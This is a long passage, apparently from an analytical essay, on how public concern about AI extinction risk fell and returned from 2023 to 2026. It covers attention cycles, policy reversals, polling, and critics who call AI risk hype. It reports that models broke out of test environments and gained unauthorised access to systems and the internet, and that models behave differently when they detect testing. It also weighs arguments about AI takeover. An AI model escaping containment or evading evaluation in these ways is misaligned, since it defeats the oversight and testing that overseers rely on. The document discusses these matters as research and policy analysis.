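4. Interest declines. Some people feel discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. Usually another problem is reaching its second stage.
5. Attention settles at a low level and occasionally revives. Any agencies and laws that date from the second stage carry on.

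Simonpoli (2023) gives the photograph of a drowned child on a Turkish shore as an example of an event that starts the second stage. The nearest equivalent for AI was the launch of ChatGPT, which was a success rather than a disaster.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes also benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold an audience. AI extinction risk meets the first two conditions, because no one has yet suffered from it and millions of people like using chatbots. Whether it meets the third is less clear. The end of the world is a thrilling story the first time, but reporters had no victims to interview, and a scientist repeating last year's warning isn't news.

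Other news probably helped push AI extinction risk aside in 2024, when a presidential election and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza took up much of the news coverage. Bryce and colleagues found that coverage of the opioid crisis shrank during the pandemic, so such crowding out does happen, though nobody seems to have measured it for AI extinction risk.

People who heard in 2023 that AI might kill them spent the next year using it for everyday tasks such as writing emails, and nothing terrible happened. Such ordinary experience makes a catastrophe harder to picture. It is weak evidence of safety, though, because the warnings were mostly about systems that nobody had built yet, and AI kept improving while concern fell.

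Beliefs that rest on little information should be the easiest to lose. At the low point in 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of people overall. This fits the idea that less informed people lost their concern first, but frequent users of AI were more worried than other people in April 2023, so the gap may have existed before the decline.

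### The policy reversals of 2024 and 2025

Kasperson and colleagues' framework also covers attenuation by institutions, which was common. Most of the governments' reversals had causes other than voters losing interest.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, follow it, and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, after heavy lobbying by its opponents, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes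 the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Fading public interest doesn't explain the veto well, since the legislature had passed the bill while concern was falling.

Federal policy changed mainly because the presidency changed hands. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, a year when hardly any voters named technology as the country's most important problem. Trump would probably have revoked the order even if public concern had stayed at its 2023 level.

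The focus of the international summits changed too. Britain had called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, although one of Britain's complaints was that the declaration did too little to address national security.

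Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government mainly wanted to keep the institute out of arguments about bias and free speech, though the change looked like a retreat from extinction risk. The institute was to concentrate on serious dangers, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or in making chemical or biological weapons. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both bodies survived under their new names, as Downs would have expected. The European Union's duties for makers of the most powerful models took effect that August.

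Industry leaders also changed their tone. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing system. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

None of this seems to have kept public concern down for long. YouGov's measure of concern about AI extinction was already rising in the month the US government renamed its AI institute.

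### The case for talking about jobs and children instead

Some campaigners concluded that extinction was the wrong thing to warn about. In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues argued that three years of prominent statements about extinction had not produced a mass movement, and that warnings about harm people could relate to their own lives would do better. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine.

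Their ranking of messages, which put jobs and children above extinction, came from a survey that October. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. They wanted to find which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

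Trippenbach and colleagues suggested three reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with things that relate to their own experience. These are established findings in psychology, but the researchers acknowledged having no direct evidence that they explain reactions to AI.

The test has other limits. It ranks messages against each other, but a message that comes last may still persuade many people. It also used only three messages per theme, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the score for mental health. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore lead to less action than its score suggests.

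The larger hope was that laws passed to protect children or workers, such as those requiring testing before release and independent audits, would also guard against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues compared this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental cause. They accepted that the effort might go no further than age limits for chatbots.

### How concern returned

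Concern about extinction began to recover before anyone had adopted this advice, rising six points between March and June 2025. Other worries in YouGov's polls grew by about as much. The share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and concern about dependence on technology and loss of creativity rose similarly. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Worry about extinction therefore seems to have risen as part of a general shift toward negative views of AI, rather than because of a particular warning about extinction.

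Two big campaigns followed that autumn. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In October the Future of Life Institute released the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, whose signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry. In a poll for the campaign, Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe, though the group had an obvious interest in that result. The campaigns probably raised the subject's prominence more than the number of worried people, since YouGov's figure the following spring was only two points higher than in June 2025.

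Unlike earlier events, some of those in 2026 involved AI systems doing things their makers had not intended. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts. Both companies paused some evaluations. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and the company's head of alignment science replied that he was right. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, after one of them had gained limited access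 to the internet.

Criminal use of AI added to the alarm. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI tools. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The attacks are evidence that AI helps criminals, but only weak evidence that it might escape control.

On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. This fits what Kasperson and colleagues call a ripple effect, as executives' statements about a risk are now being used in a lawsuit against their companies.

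### What people worried about in 2026

Extinction was far from the most common worry about AI. In spring 2026, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about a range of possible effects of AI, and asked about the end of the human race in a separate question.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% |
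| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% | 29% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 27% |

The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Most of them seem to have been thinking of other people's jobs, since only 36% of workers in YouGov's spring poll were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut, about the same as in 2023.

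Children and the environment also ranked above extinction. YouGov reported that in March 2026, 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That question covered all technology, not just AI. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reported that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. Worry about electricity bills is harder to measure, but it was clearer in the campaign for the November midterm elections. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, chatbots for children and utility bills that people blamed on data centres.

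After Coxon's resignation, polls found much more concern about extinction, but pollsters were asking different questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. That wording is looser than YouGov's, so comparing the 73% with YouGov's 45% does not show how much September's events changed opinion. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

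Some news outlets made the public's alarm sound greater than it was. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appear to describe the same September poll. The Express Tribune reported that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also drew on a Politico poll from that week, but people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

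One person can also have both worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported. He then said that people relate to *The Terminator*, in which robots kill almost everybody. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A politician who promised to regulate AI could appeal to both groups without saying which danger the rules were for.

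In Jain's early summer poll, few people treated extinction as a reason to vote. The November results don't show whether the events of September changed this. The publication Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races.

### Which explanation fits a fall and a return

After a pure informational cascade about a danger collapses, the worry does not return without new evidence. Cascades did form again in Goeree and colleagues' laboratory, but the volunteers had private evidence, and most people have none about AI extinction. The decline after 2023 was also slow and partial, which would be unusual for a consensus based only on imitation. Most people stayed concerned, which imitation does not explain, though it may explain why others lost their concern.

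Downs's cycle explains well why interest faded and why the institutes remained. It also allows for revivals, but Downs expected them to be occasional and gave no way to predict when they would come. By September 2026, AI was getting more attention than it had in 2023.

The amplification framework explains the return more easily, because new events can always send new signals. An AI model that breaks out of a test environment has high signal value, much as a small reactor accident does. But the framework would have fitted just as well if concern had stayed low, because an analyst could then have cited Vance's speech and the renamed institutes as examples of attenuation.

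Worry about extinction had returned to 45% by April 2026, before the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation. In May, 71% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too fast, according to YouGov (2026), compared with 64% in the October poll that Fortune reported, which worded the question differently. The alarming events of that summer and autumn therefore cannot have caused the recovery. More plausibly, people were reacting to the technology itself as it spread into their work and their children's lives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more and liking it less.

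September's events probably raised concern further. Coxon's posts spread from person to person, as in a cascade, but they also gave readers the new information that a researcher with three years inside the leading companies thought the danger was close. Asking YouGov's question again after several months without a new incident would be the best way to separate the two effects. If the extra worry came mainly from people copying one another, much of it should be gone by then.

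## Campaigns that call AI risk hype or panic

While worry about AI extinction fell and rose again, some commentators argued that it had never been more than a panic. The cascade model applies to their claims too, since social pressure can also silence people about a real danger. Kuran and Sunstein imagined a case in which global warming is a grave problem but people treat anyone who says so as a fanatic. Those who privately agree then keep quiet, and it takes longer for enough people to speak up.

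Companies that would bear the cost of new rules have a reason to encourage that silence. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups used the disaster to campaign for stricter safeguards. Oil and shipping companies responded by drawing attention to false alarms that some environmentalists had raised in the past, though past false alarms don't rule out a real danger later.

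### The technopanic argument

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, has long used the word "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) applied it to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, published by the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. They accepted that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics argue calmly, but objected to rhetoric that frightens politicians into passing strict rules, which could deprive society of useful inventions.

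They listed four signs of a technopanic: quasi-religious language about godlike machines, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no mention of what those controls would cost. Any policy proposal can fairly be criticized for ignoring its costs. But all four signs describe how someone writes, and a person warning of a real danger could show all of them.

Their best evidence concerned the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They cited Struckman and Kupiec, who had interviewed early signatories and found that most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed it even though he "disagreed with almost every line". People often sign letters they only partly agree with, so this need not be dishonest. But anyone who assumed that all 31,810 signatories feared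 extinction was badly misled.

### The industry's version

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, published *AI Will Save the World* a week after the extinction statement of May 2023. He dismissed the idea that software will come to life and decide to murder everyone as something from the movies (Andreessen, 2023). Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes Andreessen's argument that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. The list leaves out technologies that people should have feared sooner, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, so it cannot show how often such fears are wrong.

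Andreessen divided people alarmed about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The names come from Prohibition, when some Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. His bootleggers were people who hoped to profit from the panic over AI. Lazar and colleagues, who disagreed with him about much else, also suspected that company heads would gain from the rules they were requesting.

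### The academic critique

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, dismissed the extinction statement as "a media stunt". She thought it made AI companies' products look more powerful than they were and drew attention away from the harm they were already doing. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna later expanded the case against AI hype in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Lazar and colleagues added that people who will not deal with the harms AI causes today have little reason to trust themselves to handle future ones.

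In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that a superintelligent AI could conceivably kill everyone, but thought it too unlikely to be a global priority. They compared the case for making it one to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero puts it ahead of every other problem.

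The comparison applies to anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but not to Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, or to the median AI researcher, who put it at 5%. Someone who believes either figure can treat extinction as an ordinary large risk, without assuming infinite stakes.

These academics and Thierer agree that the alarm is exaggerated. Thierer and Andreessen fear it will lead to too much regulation, while the academics mostly want more regulation of the AI that people already use.

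### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

Richards and colleagues gave the clearest account of how talk of extinction might distract from AI's present risks. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funders have limited budgets. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper on the subject by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who worried about "where the spotlight isn't", such as on a biased algorithm that turns someone down for a loan.

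Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pointed out that the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction depends on two steps. The talk must cause some change, such as more investment in AI or a larger role for company heads in policy debates, and that change must reduce attention to present harm. They found little support for either step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic harm but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but readers can easily check the examples.

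Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans.

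Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

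| Effect of reading the extinction headlines on the average rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing immediate harm as well. Every group in the June experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe. The exception in the table is the fall of 0.42 in May, which fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment.

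A few headlines cannot reproduce the effect of months of coverage, and the participants were not legislators or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions are distracted.

The evidence about institutions is weaker. An online analysis from late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, looked for signs that people concerned with present harms were losing attention or funding. Google searches for their best-known advocates and organisations had held steady or grown since the warnings of spring 2023. Two large foundations were still making grants to such groups, and ten American philanthropies had just promised them more than $200 million. Copyright was a possible exception, because searches about it tended to be lower when interest in extinction was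 higher.

Those figures cannot show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings, because ChatGPT was increasing interest in everything to do with AI. The Bletchley summit is a more plausible case of the warnings distracting from present harms. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other bodies were already handling the wider harms.

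Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also claimed that extinction gets most of the attention while other risks get too little. Allaham and colleagues' count of news articles contradicts this, since existential risks appeared in only about 7% of the articles that reported any harm or risk from AI. The claim may still have been true for a few weeks in mid-2023.

### Has AI turned out to be weaker than its makers said?

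If AI were mostly hype, its progress should have disappointed people by now, and in August 2025 it seemed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. In the *New Yorker*, Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better. That November, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputed each step in the argument that AI will improve itself explosively, become superintelligent and then turn lethal.

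The suggestion that progress had stalled was wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. On 14 January a METR researcher published forecasts for the whole of 2026. Within weeks the software engineering forecasts looked "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

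In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

This is strong evidence against the view that AI companies were selling a technology that had stopped improving, but it does not refute everything critics mean by hype. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, although the chart measures software engineering tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration since 2024 but warned that it may be smaller where correct answers are hard to verify.

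Doubts about the economics also remain. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the claim that human-level AI is only months away as central to AI companies' pitch to investors. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, argues that the greater danger is financial. Both could be right even if METR's figures are exact, because investors can overpay for shares in a quickly improving technology.

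Faster progress also leaves open whether an AI could take over. Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so it would have a reason to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy, from mining to repairs. Building such an economy would be a long process, and they thought people could stop it at many points.

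Swoboda and colleagues replied that a system far more intelligent than people could make money on financial markets and persuade people to do what it needed. This is plausible if such a system exists, but they assume the abilities that sceptics doubt. Sceptics also assume that people will notice the danger and act. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would see what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

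OpenAI's 11-day halt to training in September 2026 supports Richards and colleagues' claim that people can intervene, but it is hard to know from one case whether they would do so if stopping meant much greater losses.

### Who repeats the dismissals, and what it costs to disagree

Dismissals of a risk can spread by repetition as easily as warnings can. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues took their definition of a technopanic from an earlier Thierer article and parts of their history of 2023 from Weiss-Blatt's own writing. They also cited Richards and colleagues and quoted Bender, but said little about how differently those critics would regulate AI.

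Even less likely allies made the distraction claim. Swoboda and colleagues found versions of it in a *Nature* editorial and in remarks by Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the big AI companies. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the *Washington Post* published a similarly dismissive piece a week after *Nature*'s editorial. The writers may have copied one another, or they may have been reacting separately to the extinction statement, which had appeared only a few weeks earlier.

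There is social pressure on this side too. Andreessen's talk of hysteria makes worry embarrassing, and From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* goes further, arguing that if progress is a moral good, some people must be "a fundamental moral evil". An investor whose peers talk like this has a reason to keep quiet about private fears, just as a junior employee at a company that warns of catastrophe may keep quiet about doubts. We know a good deal about AI researchers' views from anonymous surveys, but there seems to be no comparable survey of technology investors.

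Each side accuses the other of manipulating the public. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* is a letter from Andrew Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but criticises organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Trippenbach and colleagues did test which warnings people found most compelling, and published the results. Political campaigns normally choose messages because they work, and that doesn't make the messages false.

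Both sides also have financial backing or interests. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues pointed out that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars training people to work on the danger of rogue AI. They quoted the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who said that funders who prioritized extinction risk had deliberately built up interest in the field. On the other side, Andreessen's firm profits if AI companies grow, and one of Richards's co-authors is a vice president at Google. But Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had no such obvious stake, and their argument overlaps heavily with Richards's, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole critique to financial interest.

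### Industry money in the 2026 midterms

The industry's largest effort to influence AI policy targeted elections through super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation, and its founding backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main rival, Public First, supports regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic.

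The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. He lost his primary in June. Other politicians could reasonably conclude that writing such a bill would lead to costly campaigns against them. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", in which case it was unlikely to calm the public.

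*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by October the AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a move that a watchdog group alleged broke disclosure rules.

The November results were poor for the AI industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that loss and says that most of the Republicans AI groups had backed also lost. Public First, a rival group, called the results a crushing blow to the industry. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the AI and cryptocurrency industries’ groups together. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, and they had spent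 $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The AI groups had mostly avoided competitive races, so much of the money spent on the losing side probably came from the cryptocurrency industry.

The losses are weak evidence of what voters think about extinction. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gave opposition to data centres as one influence on key races, but people can oppose a data centre without fearing for humanity. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the groups' victories mostly came in seats their candidates were always going to win, so the victories don't show much support for the industry either.

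### "Cascade" as an accusation

Anyone who wants to dismiss a popular fear can call it a cascade. In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen called the concept the most important idea he had come across in 20 years and said he was trying to start a cascade about cascades. He applied it to journalists, politicians, activists and professors, and also to company founders, whose job, he wrote, is to set off a cascade around their product.

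By that account, enthusiasm for AI is as likely to be a cascade as fear of it. Andreessen also wrote that nobody can judge a topic's importance by whether it has set off a cascade or how large the cascade is. He was right, and the point weakens his earlier essay, in which he acknowledged that a moral panic may begin with a legitimate concern. Even proof that the public was panicking about AI would not answer that concern.

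Kuran and Sunstein described how opposing cascades can occur at the same time. Some American lawyers came to see *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision on abortion, as a great advance in civil rights, while others saw it as a notorious judicial error. In each camp, people relied largely on what their colleagues seemed to think, and those who disagreed faced consequences. The existence of both cascades does not show whether the Court decided the case correctly.

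Some of the people who warn that AI could cause human extinction have probably copied one another, and so have some of those who call the warnings hype. Even if each group proved this about the other, it would not change how dangerous AI is.

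## Rules meant to keep regulation steady during a scare, applied to AI

Kuran and Sunstein wanted officials to check whether a public fear was justified before acting on it, and to notice serious dangers that the public overlooked. They cited an estimate from the 1990s that the US government could save another 60,000 lives a year at no extra cost if it chose its safety rules better. Their proposals dealt with hazards such as pesticides and waste dumps. The proposals that need a known probability are the hardest to apply to AI.

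### Penalties for false alarms

Product defamation laws let producers sue people who spread falsehoods about their goods. By 1999, 12 states had such laws for perishable foods, where a sudden scare can ruin growers. Kuran and Sunstein saw a case for these laws because true statements often fail to correct false ones during a cascade. Newspapers that hold back a frightening story lose readers to rivals, and people who might defend the product worry about their reputations. The threat of damages could make campaigners check their facts first.

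These laws generally cover only statements the speaker knew were false. Texas beef producers who sued the television host Oprah Winfrey lost, apparently because they had no evidence that she knowingly said anything false. NRDC seems to have believed its estimate for Alar, so such a law would probably not have stopped that scare. A stricter law might deter people from reporting real hazards. Kuran and Sunstein thought the laws were at least as likely to do good as harm, but admitted they could not tell whether the existing ones were too broad.

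A law like this would do almost nothing to limit exaggerated warnings of AI extinction, because nobody can prove a prediction false in advance, and the people who make such predictions usually believe them. The closest thing in AI was OpenAI's agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company, even truthfully. California has since passed a law that protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

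### Ranking the risks

Kuran and Sunstein wanted Congress to set up a committee that would compare risks of every kind, publish a ranking, and have power over laws and spending. Its hearings would slow Congress down when it was rushing to act. They thought the committee might have kept the Superfund programme smaller after Love Canal. Lobbyists would certainly target it, but Kuran and Sunstein hoped that a public ranking would show what was lost by giving in to them.

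Researchers have started to rank AI risks, but they have no power over budgets. The MIT AI Risk Repository collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 types. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, then asked 272 experts to rate the 24 types over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may revise their answers in later rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, and seeing reasons as well as ratings should make experts less likely to be misled when they copy one another.

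The experts rated how much harm each type of risk would do by late 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They rated each type twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective steps. The table shows the five types with the highest average severity, along with AI misalignment, the type closest to the usual account of extinction.

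| Type of risk | Average severity, no new protections | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | Chance of catastrophe, practical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
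| AI misalignment | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

The top five are almost tied, and the order depends on the measure. Misalignment is more likely than false information to end in catastrophe, but false information has the higher average severity. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three types that worried them most, no type got more than 27%. These results would give little help to a committee that wanted to rank its priorities by science.

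The scale is also poorly suited to extinction risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Hurricane Harvey did about $125 billion of damage, so the top score covers both a storm of that size and human extinction. Saeri and colleagues warned that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The study's second scenario is more useful, because the experts expected practical steps to roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from several of the worst risks.

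### Checking the claims

Kuran and Sunstein thought that early, well-publicised peer review might have contained the scares over Love Canal and Alar. This is doubtful for Alar, because the EPA's advisers had rejected the mouse study behind NRDC's figure four years before the scare. Their review did not prevent the scare, and it delayed a ban that the EPA later decided was justified.

Reviewers can also be part of a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein suggested keeping them anonymous, since scientists may be reluctant to publicly question a popular belief. They added that where events are hard to predict, experts who use models can be more overconfident than ordinary people, a problem that may also affect predictions about AI.

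The nearest AI equivalent is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and companies, campaign groups and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and also Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in 2023 that avoiding extinction from AI was not an urgent priority. The report is therefore hard to dismiss as the work of one camp, although its chairman, Yoshua Bengio, had signed the extinction statement. Its reviewers were not anonymous, and it makes no policy recommendations.

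An annual review is too slow to check a claim during a scare. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November METR's figure had reached 27 hours, though for tasks that models completed only half the time.

Kuran and Sunstein therefore also wanted a body that would run new tests as soon as a frightening claim appeared. The government AI institutes in Britain and the United States can do some of this. They can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, much as a laboratory can test whether a chemical causes tumours in mice. But Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often do not disclose key information.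 Tests of present models also cannot show that a future model will not escape control.

Kuran and Sunstein, writing when the web was new, proposed putting the results on a public website. It would give the probability of each risk simply enough for a high-school student to understand, with more detail underneath, and let opponents post evidence and rebuttals. It would also post anonymous surveys next to surveys that identified the respondents, so readers could see when people were hiding their opinions. They preferred a private organisation to run it, because people might not trust the government. They accepted that many people would never look at it.

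For AI, the survey idea is the most promising of their proposals. Anonymous surveys of researchers exist, and so do long lists of signatures, but there seems to be no site that puts them side by side and keeps them up to date. A page on the probability of extinction would be less helpful, since it would have to list figures from nearly zero to 99.99%.

### Reports from companies and promises made in advance

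Ordinary readers, and even legislators, have no private evidence about AI, and this lack of evidence is one of the conditions for a cascade. Laws that make companies disclose what they know can give them some evidence.

California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, by Alex Bores, has similar requirements, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, partly because companies with powerful models might otherwise be increasingly tempted to cut back on safety.

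These laws give officials evidence from several companies, including some that would rather say nothing. A report could also start a scare, for instance by revealing that a model had escaped its test environment, even if it did no damage. California reduces that danger by keeping individual reports confidential and publishing an anonymised summary each year, but the public then has to trust the state to interpret the reports properly. If the definition of an incident is too broad, officials may miss serious reports among trivial ones, a complaint Jack Clark of Anthropic made about an early version of the RAISE Act.

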